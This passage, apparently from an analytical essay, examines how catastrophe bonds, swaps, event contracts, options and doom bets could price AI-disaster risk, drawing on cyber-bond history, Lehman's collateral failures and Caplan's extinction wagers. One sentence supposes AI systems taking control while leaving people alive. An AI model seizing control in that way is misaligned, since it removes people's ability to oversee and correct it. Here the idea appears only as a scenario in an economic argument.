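People in the market disagree about why the premium fell. Executives at Gallagher Securities, which arranged Beazley's deal, said the extra charge for novelty had "disappeared". AM Best thought it had shrunk but not disappeared, and suggested that part of the fall might reflect how much the sponsors had told investors about their portfolios and modelling. Investors were also putting a lot of money into catastrophe bonds of every kind. Insurance Insider's *Bond sponsors adding soft market features while spreads hold up* (2026) reports that the average spread across the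 market fell from 11.31% in January 2023 to 5.61% in May 2026.

Investors' experience of losses can explain very little of the fall. A bond with a 1% yearly chance of loss has a 97% chance of going three years without one, and a bond with a 5% yearly chance has an 86% chance. Investors therefore could not have told from a few quiet years which kind they owned. They grew more comfortable with the risk and had more money to invest, without learning much about how often the bonds would take losses.

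An AI bond would probably follow a similar path from a worse starting point. Reti and Weil's premium of 10–14% is 5 to 7 times their expected loss, about the same multiple that cyber sponsors paid in late 2025. Beazley's 2024 multiple would be a better guide to a first deal, and at that multiple the premium on a 2% risk would be about 21%. Beazley also had advantages that an AI developer would lack. Cyber insurers were collecting around $15 billion a year in premiums by 2023, so modellers had claims to study. For the 2025 bond, Moody's modelled the risk and CyberCube gave a second opinion, according to Reinsurance News.

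### How investors took Claude Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model tested those prices within months. Rumors of the model set off a sell-off in cybersecurity shares in late March 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026), and in April Anthropic said the model was too dangerous for a normal public release. The International Monetary Fund warned that new AI models could turn cyber risk into a "macro-financial shock", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic to brief global financial regulators on cyber flaws*.

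Modellers reconsidered their assumptions before any large claim arrived. CyberCube's catastrophe model has a "High" setting for times when attacks become easier or attackers become bolder, and CyberCube suggested that both might now be happening. Weiss, in *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry’s Glass Jaw?*, advised fellow actuaries to recheck how often their models assume attacks happen. By April, the expected loss Beazley's investors had seen in December was therefore open to doubt, although nothing had happened to the bond.

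Man Group was confident in the existing bonds because of their high attachment points and "per-occurrence" structure, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* (2026). In a per-occurrence bond, a single event has to pass the threshold on its own. Thirty separate attacks costing an insurer $50 million each would total $1.5 billion but would not trigger a bond that starts at $1 billion per event.

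That is a good argument if AI mainly makes ordinary attacks more common. In the 2025 presentation, Matthew Berninger of the broker Marsh McLennan imagined an attacker who goes from 10 attacks a week to 100. The argument is weaker for Chubb's 2025 bond, the first large cyber bond to add up losses over a year, because more attacks could trigger it without any single disaster, depending on which losses count. Yet AM Best gives its multiple as 5.4, near the bottom of the range for Beazley's per-occurrence bonds. Neither kind of bond is safe if a more capable model lets one attack spread much further.

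Man Group is not a neutral judge, since Artemis reports that it has argued cyber could become the market's third major risk. But the premiums gave investors a reason to stay calm. If the chance of loss on Beazley's 2025 bond rose almost threefold, its 8.83% premium would still be 2.29 times the expected loss, the same multiple as the average new bond in mid-2026.

There appear to be no published resale prices to show whether other investors agreed. New deals have been scarce too, although Beazley returned in late November 2026, seeking to raise at least $200 million with a cyber bond, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

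### Why a 2% risk can cost 11%

Pain found in interviews with market specialists that investors are less sure that cyber disasters are independent of the stock market than they are about hurricanes, because one cyber incident could hit many companies and pull down the prices of many assets. The same doubt applies to AI.

Suppose an event has a yearly chance p of 2%, and that it would also cut investors' total wealth by 30%. A dollar is worth more to someone who has just lost money. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to wealth raised to the power −γ, where γ is called relative risk aversion. With γ = 5, a dollar after the event is worth

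m = 0.7⁻⁵ = 5.95

times as much as a dollar in an ordinary year. Now let an investor sell a small amount of protection for a premium of s per dollar covered. In an ordinary year the investor gains s, and in a disaster the investor loses 1 − s. The sale is just worthwhile when

(1 − p) × s = p × m × (1 − s)

which gives

s = pm / (pm + 1 − p) = 0.119 / 1.099 = 10.8%

Investors who know the event has a 2% chance would therefore price it as if the chance were about 11%. Economists call this higher figure the market-implied, or risk-neutral, probability. The table gives the break-even premium for the same 2% event under other assumptions.

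| Fall in investors' wealth | γ = 2 | γ = 5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 4.0% | 10.8% | 41.9% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 39.5% | 95.4% |

With a 30% fall in wealth and γ = 5, a 12% premium therefore corresponds to a true chance of disaster of about 2.2%, even before fees and trading costs. Someone who thinks investors would lose nothing else and want no profit would infer a 12% chance of disaster from the same premium, and the price alone cannot show who is right.

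The three kinds of AI risk fall in different parts of the table. A failure confined to one hospital group belongs in the top row. An AI investment bust belongs much lower, because AI companies make up so much of the stock market. But if AI accidents tend to come in boom years, when investors are 20% richer, the break-even premium on a 2% risk falls to 0.8%. In theory, people who expect AI to make shareholders rich before it causes a disaster should find protection against that disaster cheap.

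### Does not knowing the odds raise the price?

Practitioners often say that investors charge extra because nobody knows the true chance of a loss. Man Group partly explains the higher premiums on cyber bonds this way, and Froot and Posner (2000), in *Issues in the Pricing of Catastrophe Risk*, name Warren Buffett among those who hold the general view. Froot and Posner themselves argue that uncertainty about the odds should hardly affect a fair price.

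Suppose an investor, Ann, knows that a bond has a 2% yearly chance of total loss. Another investor, Ben, thinks there is an 80% chance that the danger is imaginary and a 20% chance that the bond has a 10% yearly chance of total loss. Ben's chance of losing his money next year is 20% of 10%, which is also 2%. Because the bond has only two outcomes, he faces the same gamble as Ann and should accept the same price.

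Froot and Posner (2002), in *The Pricing of Event Risks with Parameter Uncertainty*, prove this for any estimate that is right on average. A bond earns a premium s with probability 1 − P and loses 1 − s with probability P. The investor sees only an estimate p = P + ε, where the error ε averages zero. For any power n, the average of the return raised to that power is

E[(1 − p)sⁿ + p(s − 1)ⁿ] = (1 − P)sⁿ + P(s − 1)ⁿ

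The error in the investor's estimate of P does not change the spread of the returns, their skew or any other such measure.

Uncertainty starts to matter when an investor owns several bonds and the same modelling mistake affects them all. Froot and Posner consider someone who owns one bond with a 1% chance of loss and a 4% premium and is thinking of buying a second like it. The events that trigger the bonds are independent, but the estimates of their probability share the same error, which has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. This gives the bonds a correlation of σ²/(P(1 − P)), or about 1%, where σ is that standard deviation and P is the chance of loss. The investor needs only about 0.02 percentage points more premium on the second bond. The premium is 3 points above the expected loss, so uncertainty explains almost none of that gap.

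Ben's ignorance about AI is much greater than this, but the result still holds. Suppose he buys two bonds that each pay an 8% premium and, by his estimate, have a 2% average chance of loss. The standard deviation of the shared error is 4 points, and the correlation between the bonds' losses is about 8%. By Froot and Posner's formula, he needs an extra 0.34 points on the second bond. That is about 16 times as much as in their example, but still small compared with the 6 points he already earns above the expected loss.

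Froot and Posner blamed high premiums on reinsurers, which set prices while holding large, undiversified positions. They expected premiums to fall as other investors undercut the reinsurers. Multiples fell from about 4 in their example to 2.29 in mid-2026, despite a jump in 2023. The fall in cyber premiums also fits their account.

Their result depends on two assumptions that look doubtful for AI. One is that the estimate is right on average. They thought it unlikely that investors distrust the models and privately expect more losses, because gut feeling should not beat a sophisticated model that uses historical data. That is reasonable for hurricanes, but a model of AI accidents would have almost no history in it, so an investor who saw an official estimate of 2% and assumed 5% would not be obviously unreasonable. The resulting premium would look like a charge for uncertainty but would reflect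 the investor's higher estimate.

The other assumption is that the event is independent of financial markets. After one AI catastrophe, Ben would raise his estimate for the following year from 2% to 10%. Other investors would revise their views too, and the prices of AI shares and other AI bonds could fall by far more than the accident itself had cost. Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer (2013), in *Parameter Learning in General Equilibrium*, similarly found that learning about unknown risks strongly amplifies the impact of a shock across a whole economy. So not knowing the odds can raise the price of AI protection, mainly because a first disaster could cause these wider losses.

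Uncertainty can also reduce what buyers will pay. Acharya, Johnson and colleagues (2024) modelled an economy in which nobody knows how often disasters arrive. People in the model spend less on insurance against the next disaster than they would if they knew the rate, because they put more weight on the possibility that good times will effectively last forever.

### What an unsold bond reveals

Reti and Weil would treat a failure to sell their bonds as a warning about AI, but a bond can go unsold, or never reach the market, for many other reasons. For example, by September 2026 no sponsor had sold a large cyber bond that year. Brittany Baker of CyberCube said in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) that investors wanted more of them than sponsors were offering. Sponsors had stayed away because ordinary reinsurance was cheap, so the lack of new bonds was not a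 warning about Mythos.

Each explanation would leave different evidence.

| Why the bond might not sell | What else one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Investors think the event is likely | They ask for a much higher premium, and other cover for the same event is expensive too |
| The sponsor can get cheaper cover elsewhere | The sponsor withdraws and buys reinsurance |
| Investors don't trust the trigger | The same risk sells with a simpler trigger |
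| Funds' rules don't allow them to buy the risk | Specialists buy some, and demand grows as the rules change |
| The bond is too small to be worth studying | A larger bond on the same terms sells |
| The bond would lose money in a market crash | Bonds on small, contained accidents sell more easily |
| Money is scarce in the whole market | Hurricane bonds are hard to sell as well |

A failed bond sale is good evidence that AI is dangerous only when the bond would probably have sold if AI were fairly safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is as dangerous as Reti and Weil fear. If bonds would fail to sell 90% of the time in that case and 70% of the time if AI were fairly safe, a failed sale should raise their estimate only to 36%. If the 70% were 20% instead, their estimate should rise to 66%. For a first bond with an untested trigger and an index that doesn't exist yet,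 70% seems more realistic than 20%.

Nor does an easy sale show that AI is safe, since the trigger may be very narrow.

Changes in the price of a familiar contract are better evidence than a single sale or failure. If Beazley's new bond covers a similar risk to the 2025 one, its multiple can be compared with last year's average of 6.84. A much higher multiple, while those on hurricane bonds stayed low, would suggest that investors had become more worried about cyberattacks since Mythos. A similar multiple would suggest that they had not, or that the new modelling had already raised the expected loss, so the premium would need checking too.

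## What would such an instrument cost, and who could trade it?

Besides the premium, the sponsor of a catastrophe bond pays several firms to bring it to market, and their fees are about the same for a small bond as for a large one.

### Lawyers, modellers and the $1.5 million bill

A typical sponsor pays the modelling firm, the lawyers and a structuring agent, who designs the bond's terms, according to Wharton. Hong Kong refunds these costs to attract issuers, and the rules in the Insurance Authority's *Pilot Insurance-linked Securities Grant Scheme* (2021) list further fees for trustees, administrators, auditors, rating agencies and the regulator. The sponsor also pays the calculation agent, which is often the modelling firm.

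Few totals have been published for the cost of issuing a catastrophe bond, but they are similar. Artemis' *A price driven placement strategy can make smaller catastrophe bonds cost effective* (2012) reports that the reinsurer Munich Re put the fixed costs of its own then-recent bonds at roughly $1.5 million. According to Artemis, Hong Kong refunds up to HK$12 million, also about $1.5 million, on a bond of three years or more, and Singapore's scheme paid up to 2 million Singapore dollars. The two governments' figures are subsidy caps, not measured costs, and Munich Re's is 14 years old, so $1.5 million is probably low today.

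The next table spreads $1.5 million over two three-year bonds. It assumes a premium of 10%, the bottom of Reti and Weil's range, and their expected loss of 2%.

| | $20 million bond | $200 million bond |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Fixed costs per year, as a share of cover | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Premiums over three years | $6 million | $60 million |
| **Total yearly cost, as a share of cover** | **12.5%** | **10.25%** |
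| Average payout over three years | $1.2 million | $12 million |

The sponsor of the small bond would pay its advisers more than it could expect to receive from investors. Munich Re put the practical minimum at about $100 million, although it had just issued a $75 million bond itself. Deals have grown since then, to an average of $302 million in the first half of 2025, according to Aon Securities.

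Munich Re suggested two ways to make a small bond affordable. If investors offer more money than the sponsor wants, the sponsor can hold a second round of bidding at a lower premium. On a $50 million, four-year bond, cutting the annual premium by half a percentage point would save $1 million, equal to two-thirds of the fixed costs. The sponsor can also spread the fixed costs over a longer term. Neither looks promising for AI, since a first AI bond is unlikely to attract more money than the sponsor wants, and few investors would want to fix the terms for longer than three years.

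A private sale is more realistic. Hannover Re's first cloud outage bond provided $13.75 million of cover. Costs of $1.5 million would have been 11% of that, so the bond must have cost much less to arrange. Private bonds often do without a rating and some of the outside firms, but the savings can be smaller than they look, according to an interview described in Artemis' *Private cat bond or ILS transactions may be more expensive*. Private bonds are also harder to resell.

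Several sponsors could share one vehicle. The OECD's *Fostering Catastrophe Bond Markets in Asia and the Pacific* notes that countries that issue a bond together split the legal, modelling and placement costs. Five AI developers could do the same, with a separate class of notes for each so that one accident would not use up everyone's cover. They would all have to let the same modelling firm examine them, which they might resist because they are competitors.

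### What it costs to lock up the money

Full collateral gives up the savings from pooling that ordinary insurance offers, and it ties up investors' money until the bond matures. Suppose investors want 1% a year for tying up their money and for their fund manager's fees, on top of the expected loss. For an event with a 2% yearly chance, the premium would be 3%, or 1.5 times the expected loss. For an event with a 0.1% yearly chance, it would be 1.1%, or 11 times the expected loss. Neither figure includes any payment for the risk itself. Full collateral therefore makes cover for the rarest events look very expensive compared with the odds, and these include many of the AI events that people fear most.

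A reinsurer would not necessarily be cheaper, though. According to Wharton, reinsurers gain almost nothing from pooling the rarest and largest losses, and need about a dollar of capital for each dollar of cover. Their shareholders often want a higher return on that dollar than catastrophe bond investors do. Collateral is a bigger disadvantage for small, contained AI losses, which an ordinary insurer could pool.

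Investors also worry that their collateral could be held past a bond's maturity if insurers are still adding up claims. Pain gives this as one reason they prefer covering rare, large events to covering routine cyber losses.

### Resale

An investor who needs cash can try to sell a catastrophe bond to another institution, but few people trade them, and many holders keep their bonds to maturity. Pain writes that dealers can usually find a buyer, though perhaps not at a good price, especially for a new type of risk with few investors. Three of the first four large cyber bonds later traded above face value, but trading was thin.

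Herrmann and Hibbeln, cited by the OECD, found that trading in catastrophe bonds drops substantially in the season when disasters are most likely, even when there is a lot of news. Corporate bonds trade more when there is news. If AI bonds behaved like catastrophe bonds, trading in them would fall during an AI scare, and investors could learn little from the last price before it.

Resale is even harder for the sponsor, because its reinsurance contract with the vehicle normally has no market. Cowen's advice to sell protection once other people become frightened works for a put or a default swap, but the sponsor of a catastrophe bond would generally have to wait for the event.

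### Who would take each side?

Insurers have the clearest reason to buy protection, because they have already promised to pay their customers' losses. Developers might buy it too, particularly if regulators required it. One of them, Google, has already sponsored catastrophe bonds against earthquakes (Kearse, 2024, *Catastrophe Bonds 101*). Companies that rely on cloud-based AI models would want cover for outages, but mostly in amounts that suit an insurance policy better than a bond. Worried individuals would want a few thousand dollars of protection each.

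Sellers are harder to find. In 2020, specialist funds held almost three-quarters of all catastrophe bonds. Many would need their clients' permission before buying a new type of risk, and Pain found that pension fund trustees can take a long time to give it. About 10 to 15 investors bought the early cyber bonds, compared with as many as 30 to 40 for a natural disaster bond. One of Pain's interviewees guessed that cyber might eventually attract 5–10% of the funds' money, or $5–10 billion, and AI bonds would probably compete for the same share.

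Money is available at the moment. By February 2026 premiums on catastrophe bonds were back at levels last seen before Hurricane Ian in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* (2026). The obstacle is that an AI disaster might also reduce the value of the seller's shares. The ideal seller would profit from the disaster and pay out of the gains, but such sellers are rare. Short sellers of technology shares would qualify in an AI investment bust. Cybersecurity companies' shares fell on the first rumors of Claude Mythos, so these companies may not profit from AI-enabled attacks.

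A market can still form when demand from buyers is heavy. In Insurance Journal's *Predicting the Insurability of Prediction Markets* (2026), Patrick Brown of Interactive Brokers imagines a contract that pays $1 if a major hurricane hits Miami-Dade County, where the historical chance is 10% a year. If worried residents push the price up to 15 cents, speculators will sell, because that is more than a 10% chance justifies.

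Sellers of AI protection have no historical loss rate to compare the price with. A dealer who thinks the yearly chance of some AI accident could be between 0.5% and 10%, and who cannot pass the risk on, might sell protection at 12% and buy it back at 0.5%. Someone who bought a year of protection on $100,000 would pay $12,000 and get back $500 if they sold it the next day. Many dealers would prefer not to quote a price at all.

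### Who is allowed in

Access depends on whether someone wants to buy or sell protection. US rules limit most catastrophe bond sales to institutions with at least $100 million of investments. Individuals in Europe can buy shares in regulated catastrophe bond funds, which must let them withdraw money at least twice a month. But investors in these funds are selling protection. A person who fears an AI disaster wants to buy it, as a bond's sponsor does, and no fund offers that.

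To trade credit default swaps, an institution signs a master agreement with each dealer and posts margin, cash that covers changes in the contract's value. A buyer of protection on Oracle would have to post more cash if the spread fell, so an AI boom could strain the buyer's finances long before the swap expired. US law generally bars individuals from privately negotiated swaps unless they have more than $10 million invested, or more than $5 million if they are hedging a risk of their own.

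| Instrument | Who can buy protection | Smallest practical purchase | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe bond | Insurers and governments, and companies through an insurer | About $100 million, or less in a private sale | Three years |
| Credit default swap | Institutions with dealer agreements | Millions of dollars | Five years |
| Event contract | Most adults, where the law allows | Less than $1 | Days to about a year |
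| Put on a share index | Anyone whose broker allows options | Tens to thousands of dollars | Up to a few years |
| Volatility fund | Anyone with a brokerage account | One share | No end date |

### Event contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket

Event contracts are the easiest of these instruments for an individual to buy. A typical one costs between 1 and 99 cents and pays $1. The two largest platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket, handled over $18 billion in trades in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal. But Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026), a report from a US law firm, finds that sports and cryptocurrencies make up about 86–87% of the market on the largest US exchanges.

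Stakes on unusual questions can be tiny. Hiar (2026), in *You can bet on climate disasters. Business is booming*, reports that traders had put a little over $38,000 into a Polymarket contract on whether the activist Greta Thunberg would be arrested. Even the $435,000 traded on CoreWeave's bankruptcy would suit only someone hoping to win a few thousand dollars. A hospital group could not buy $50 million of cover there at any sensible price. Insurers have a further reason to stay away. Regulators let them hold less capital when they buy reinsurance, but Cole Mayer of the broker Aon told Insurance Journal that regulators were unlikely to do the same for event contracts.

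Katten also notes that it is difficult to find people to take the other side of contracts on rare events. Collateral is part of the reason. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI event with a 1% chance happens within a year. Someone who sells it for 1 cent has to lock up the other 99 cents, and would earn more from a Treasury bill paying 4%. Even a seller who didn't mind the risk would want

1 − 0.99 / 1.04 = 4.8 cents

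For a five-year contract on an event with the same 1% yearly chance, the price would be 1 − (0.99 / 1.04)⁵, or 21.8 cents, although the chance of the event over the five years is only 4.9%. This helps explain why most contracts are short. Kalshi's contract on whether the world will warm by more than 2°C by midcentury is a rare exception. If a platform paid interest on collateral, most of the gap between price and probability would disappear. The CFTC has also approved at least one platform to offer contracts on margin, which lets sellers lock up less money but brings back some counterparty risk.

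US rules on what exchanges may list are still in dispute. The CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, said in February 2026 that his agency alone oversees these platforms, while states including Nevada and New Jersey argue that many of the contracts are gambling. Federal law also lets the CFTC block contracts that involve crime, terrorism or war if it finds them contrary to the public interest, which could rule out a contract on an AI-enabled cyberattack. A contract on one company's shares or debts might instead fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Jay Clayton, the US attorney in Manhattan, has warned that a contract that pays if a share price falls below a set level could closely resemble a swap that the commission regulates.

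The CFTC brought its first insider trading case over event contracts in April 2026. Earlier that year, OpenAI fired an employee for allegedly using inside information to bet on platforms that offer such contracts.

Companies have begun to sell related products. In April 2026 a London financial firm launched a note that pays a 7% coupon if a named company is still the world's most valuable a year later. The note resembles Krishnan's AI Collapse Linked Note but is less ambitious. It suggests that a firm will issue a note on almost any outcome it can check against a public record.

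### The cost of waiting

Someone who expects a disaster but doesn't know when it will happen must keep buying protection until it does. Suppose a person with $100,000 of savings spends $3,000 every year on a one-year contract that pays ten times its price if an AI disaster happens. They plan to do this for ten years, stopping if a contract pays out.

If the disaster happens in the first year, they gain $27,000. If it happens in the tenth, they will have spent $30,000 to collect $30,000, and they would have done better leaving the money in the bank. If it never happens, they lose $30,000.

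For each dollar of premium, the buyer receives on average $10 times the yearly chance of the disaster, so the buyer breaks even when that chance is 10%. The table shows the average result for several yearly chances, ignoring interest.

| Yearly chance | Chance within ten years | Average total premiums | Average payout | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | $27,400 | $5,500 | −$22,000 |
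| 5% | 40% | $24,100 | $12,000 | −$12,000 |
| 10% | 65% | $19,500 | $19,500 | 0 |
| 15% | 80% | $16,100 | $24,100 | +$8,000 |

Someone who buys only to bet on the disaster therefore needs to think it has about a two-in-three chance of happening within ten years. Someone who puts the chance at 40%, which most people would consider extremely pessimistic, should still expect to lose half the money they spend.

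A hedger can accept worse odds. If the buyer would also lose their job in the disaster, a dollar might be worth twice as much to them afterward. They would then be risking $1 of premium for a $9 gain worth $18 to them, and the break-even yearly chance of disaster would fall to 1 in 19, or 5.3%. That is still a 42% chance over ten years.

Large institutions also struggle to judge whether such cover is worth its price. In 2023 Florida Citizens, the state-backed property insurer, considered a bond that would provide up to $500 million after a hurricane expected about once in 45 years. It would cost about $61 million in its first year, according to Artemis' *Florida Citizens board approves Lightning Re cat bond spend*. At that price, Citizens would need a full payout about once every eight years to break even. Its chairman, Carlos Beruff, called it "throwing money, you know, in the garbage",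 but the board approved the bond five to two. The finance chief had argued that Citizens might not find the same cover elsewhere, and that investors would be less willing to return if it pulled out so late. The sponsor of an AI bond would probably face similar arguments each year without a payout.

### Long-dated options and volatility funds

A put that lasts several years avoids yearly renewals, but its fixed price can end up too far below the market to protect the holder. Suppose an index stands at 100 and someone buys a five-year put at 70. If an AI boom takes the index to 200 and a disaster then cuts it in half, it is back at 100 and the put pays nothing. To stay protected, the holder would have needed to buy new puts at higher fixed prices as the market rose, adding to the cost each time. This is a serious problem for people who expect AI to make investors rich before it does harm.

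Volatility funds don't depend on a fixed price. The VIX index uses option prices to estimate how much US shares will move over the next month, and it usually jumps in a panic. Nobody can buy the index itself, so the funds hold futures on it. In calm markets, futures with later dates usually cost more than the current index level, and their prices drift down toward it as those dates approach. The fund keeps replacing them with later-dated, more expensive ones and loses a little each time.

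One of these funds, VIXM, which holds medium-term futures, lost about 90% of its value in around five years, so it would have needed a tenfold rise to recover. When Covid-19 struck in 2020 and share prices crashed, the fund rose only to where it had been about three and a half years earlier. Someone who had bought it five years before the crash, correctly expecting a disaster, would still have lost money.

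## Would the money arrive, and would it still be worth having?

The owner of a volatility fund can at least sell it on an exchange and have the cash within days, while someone who buys protection from a bank or an insurer also needs the seller to survive the disaster.

### When the seller fails in the same event

Suppose a company has bought $100 million of protection against an AI-caused attack on power grids. Losses from such an attack then bankrupt the seller, whose ordinary creditors eventually recover 40 cents on the dollar. How much the buyer receives depends on what assets or guarantees back the contract.

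| What backs the promise | Money already set aside | Buyer eventually receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the seller's word | 0 | $40 million |
| Margined swap, attack comes without warning | $5 million | $43 million |
| Margined swap, attack follows months of alarm | $60 million | $76 million |
| Full collateral in safe assets | $100 million | $100 million |
| Full collateral that has fallen to 18 cents on the dollar | $18 million | $18 million |

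In a margined swap, the seller hands the buyer cash as the contract's value rises. If investors were calm the day before the attack, the contract was worth little and the buyer held little margin. If the seller fails, the buyer has to claim the other $95 million in bankruptcy court with the seller's other creditors. Margin therefore works well in a slow AI investment bust, when spreads rise for months before a default, and poorly in a sudden accident.

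The parties may even dispute the size of the claim. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the consultancy CMRA, which wrote *Lehman Brothers*, worked on more than 18 disputes over what Lehman and its trading partners owed each other. One client was a Japanese bank that held swaps with Lehman on Icelandic borrowers, and Iceland's three largest banks collapsed within a month of Lehman's failure.

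### The four Lehman bonds

The last row of the table is based on Lehman's role in four catastrophe bonds, which made up about 4% of a $13.5 billion market, according to Insurance Insider ILS. In each one, the special purpose vehicle invested the principal and passed the returns to a Lehman subsidiary under a total return swap. In exchange, the subsidiary paid a steady rate of interest and promised to make up any fall in the investments' value. According to a Goldman Sachs spokesman quoted in Beritabiz's *Economic Calendar* (2008), Lehman also chose the investments whose losses its subsidiary had promised to cover.

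The parent company's guarantee of the subsidiary's promise added little, because the parent filed for bankruptcy first. Insurance Journal reported that the rating agency A.M. Best thought the vehicles were unlikely to find a replacement for Lehman. A new guarantor would have been taking on investments that might already have lost money. One estimate in late 2008 put Ajax Re's collateral at as little as 18 cents on the dollar and Willow Re's at 80 to 90 cents.

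The table shows what became of each note that Artemis' *Lehman Brothers related catastrophe bonds on credit watch* lists as downgraded by S&P.

| Bond | Sponsor | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Re | Allstate | $250 million | Missed an interest payment in early 2009 |
| Ajax Re | Aspen | $100 million | Defaulted after running short of money for interest due in March 2009 |
| Carillon | Munich Re | $84.5 million | Paid its interest but could not repay all the principal |
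| Newton Re | Catlin | $150 million | Defaulted at maturity in January 2011, when some investors accepted the collateral instead of cash |

Investors bore these losses even though no hurricane or earthquake had triggered the bonds. The sponsors were exposed too. If a disaster had triggered Ajax Re in full at the end of 2008, Aspen might have received about $18 million of its $100 million.

According to Dhillon in *Cutting credit*, issuers then changed the swap and collateral arrangements to separate insurance risk from credit risk, and investors came back. The Treasury-bill funds that vehicles typically use today don't need a bank to guarantee their value. A bond on AI risk should copy this arrangement exactly. Investing the collateral in the debt of data-center companies would be a poor idea, however good the yield, because an AI disaster could trigger the bond and sharply reduce the collateral's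 value on the same day.

### Weeks or years

Even a certain payout can come too late. Sellers of default swaps on Lehman settled about five weeks after its 2008 bankruptcy, whereas Lehman's unsecured creditors waited until 2012 for their first payment. Payout times for catastrophe bonds vary just as much, from weeks with a parametric trigger to years with an indemnity trigger.

For AI losses, how soon a bond paid would depend mostly on its trigger. A bond triggered by hours of outage could pay within weeks, while one that required a court to decide whether an AI system caused the damage could take five years or more. A hospital group with wages to pay could try to borrow against a disputed claim, but a lender that wanted 15% a year would advance only about $50 million against $100 million due in five years, even if it were sure the claim would succeed.

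### Why nobody would buy extinction insurance

These instruments are useful only if someone survives to receive the money, so a rational buyer would pay nothing for a contract that pays only on human extinction. A seller would accept any premium, because it would never have to pay out. The contract's fair price is zero whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in two, so the price can't be used to estimate that chance.

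Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, put the point formally. The price of an asset is

V = E[M × Y]

where Y is what the asset pays, E is the average over possible futures, and M is the value that investors today put on a dollar in a given future. M is high after a crash, when people are poor, and zero after extinction. Any future with M = 0 drops out of the average, so the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the futures in which money still has value.

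A bond that pays $1 in 2030 is worth the same as one that pays $1 in 2030 only if humanity survives, because they differ only in a future where nobody can spend the dollar. Comparing their prices would therefore reveal nothing about the risk of extinction.

One common reply is that most bad outcomes fall short of extinction. An engineered pandemic might kill millions of people and leave the banks open, or a frightening near miss might lead governments to shut down data centers. Money would still be useful in these cases, perhaps more than usual. This is a good reason for a worried person to own some protection against a loss event or a bust, but that protection doesn't help someone who expects either extinction or prosperity and very little in between. Outcomes in which AI systems take control and leave people alive are harder to judge, since a payout would depend on whether those systems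 let human courts and banks keep working.

Cowen gives the other reply, that a holder can sell once other people start to worry. Krishnan adds in Strange Loop Canon that opinion could turn quickly, because much of the public already dislikes AI. But even in a panic over extinction, a contract that pays only on extinction would be worthless to any buyer. The strategy works only with a contract, such as a stock-market put or a default swap, that also pays in milder disasters.

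Even then, the trade fails if the disaster comes without warning. The buyer who spends $3,000 a year on a contract that pays tenfold breaks even when the yearly chance of disaster is 10%. If half of all disasters came too suddenly for anyone to sell, that chance would have to be 20%. False alarms help the buyer, since a scare that comes to nothing can pay as much as a real one. The trade is therefore a bet that fear will rise while there is still time to sell, and a buyer who is right about extinction can still lose money.

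It also fails if the holder runs out of money first, as a short seller can in a long boom. Krishnan asks why worried people don't at least keep renewing long-dated puts. But a holder whose money lasts until a scare still has to judge when to sell, and waiting for a better price means betting that the scare isn't the start of the catastrophe itself.

### Paying the pessimist first

The collection problem disappears if the optimist pays the pessimist upfront. The pessimist then repays a larger sum later if the world still exists.

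The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms. Caplan paid $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. The world has not ended if any biological humans are living on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would have to pay even after a takeover that left a few survivors. If Yudkowsky dies first, the debt passes to his main heir, provided that person has inherited more than $200.

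The bet has just over three years left. Caplan sees it mainly as a bet on interest rates. Doubling $100 in 13 years, after inflation, takes a return of about 5.5% a year, so he comes out ahead if he couldn't have earned that much elsewhere.

How worried would someone have to be to take the other side? If they would otherwise borrow or lend at a real rate r, a deal that doubles the debt over T years is worth taking when the chance of the world ending is above

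1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

With r at 3%, that is about 27% for a 13-year deal. In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, paying the AI safety campaigner Greg Colbourn $250 up front in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 at the same deadline. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) notes that he would double his money in less than four years. By the same formula, Colbourn's side makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of the world ending by 2030 at roughly 44% or more.

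Colbourn had already accepted a larger bet on similar terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes how Colbourn received €10,000 in 2024 and must repay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028. The other party puts the chance of extinction at one in ten million a year.

These sums are tiny for a question this large. The pessimist has every reason to spend the money, so the optimist has to trust them to find twice as much in 2030. A lender who doesn't know the borrower would charge for the risk of default, and that charge could easily exceed the gains from betting on a disagreement about AI. Collateral would solve this problem but defeat the purpose, because a pessimist who can't touch the pledged assets has nothing extra to spend. In the discussion of the €10,000 bet, one participant could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. The two sides avoided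 some of the mistrust by making the payment a donation to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports.

Caplan also says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and he takes this as a sign that pessimists don't fully believe their own predictions. That seems a little unfair, because an ordinary loan requires payments from the first month, and someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of doom still sees a 70% chance of being left with the debt.

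### What interest rates say about doom

Investors lend to governments for 30 years without collateral. If they expected the world to end before they were repaid, they would be reluctant to lend at a normal rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in early 2023 that interest rates are therefore a test of what markets believe. This test avoids the problem with extinction insurance. Extinction would make every asset that pays in 2030 worthless, so comparing two of them can't show whether investors expect extinction. Interest rates can, because they compare money in 2030 with money now, which can be spent before then.

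Their argument rests on a standard formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

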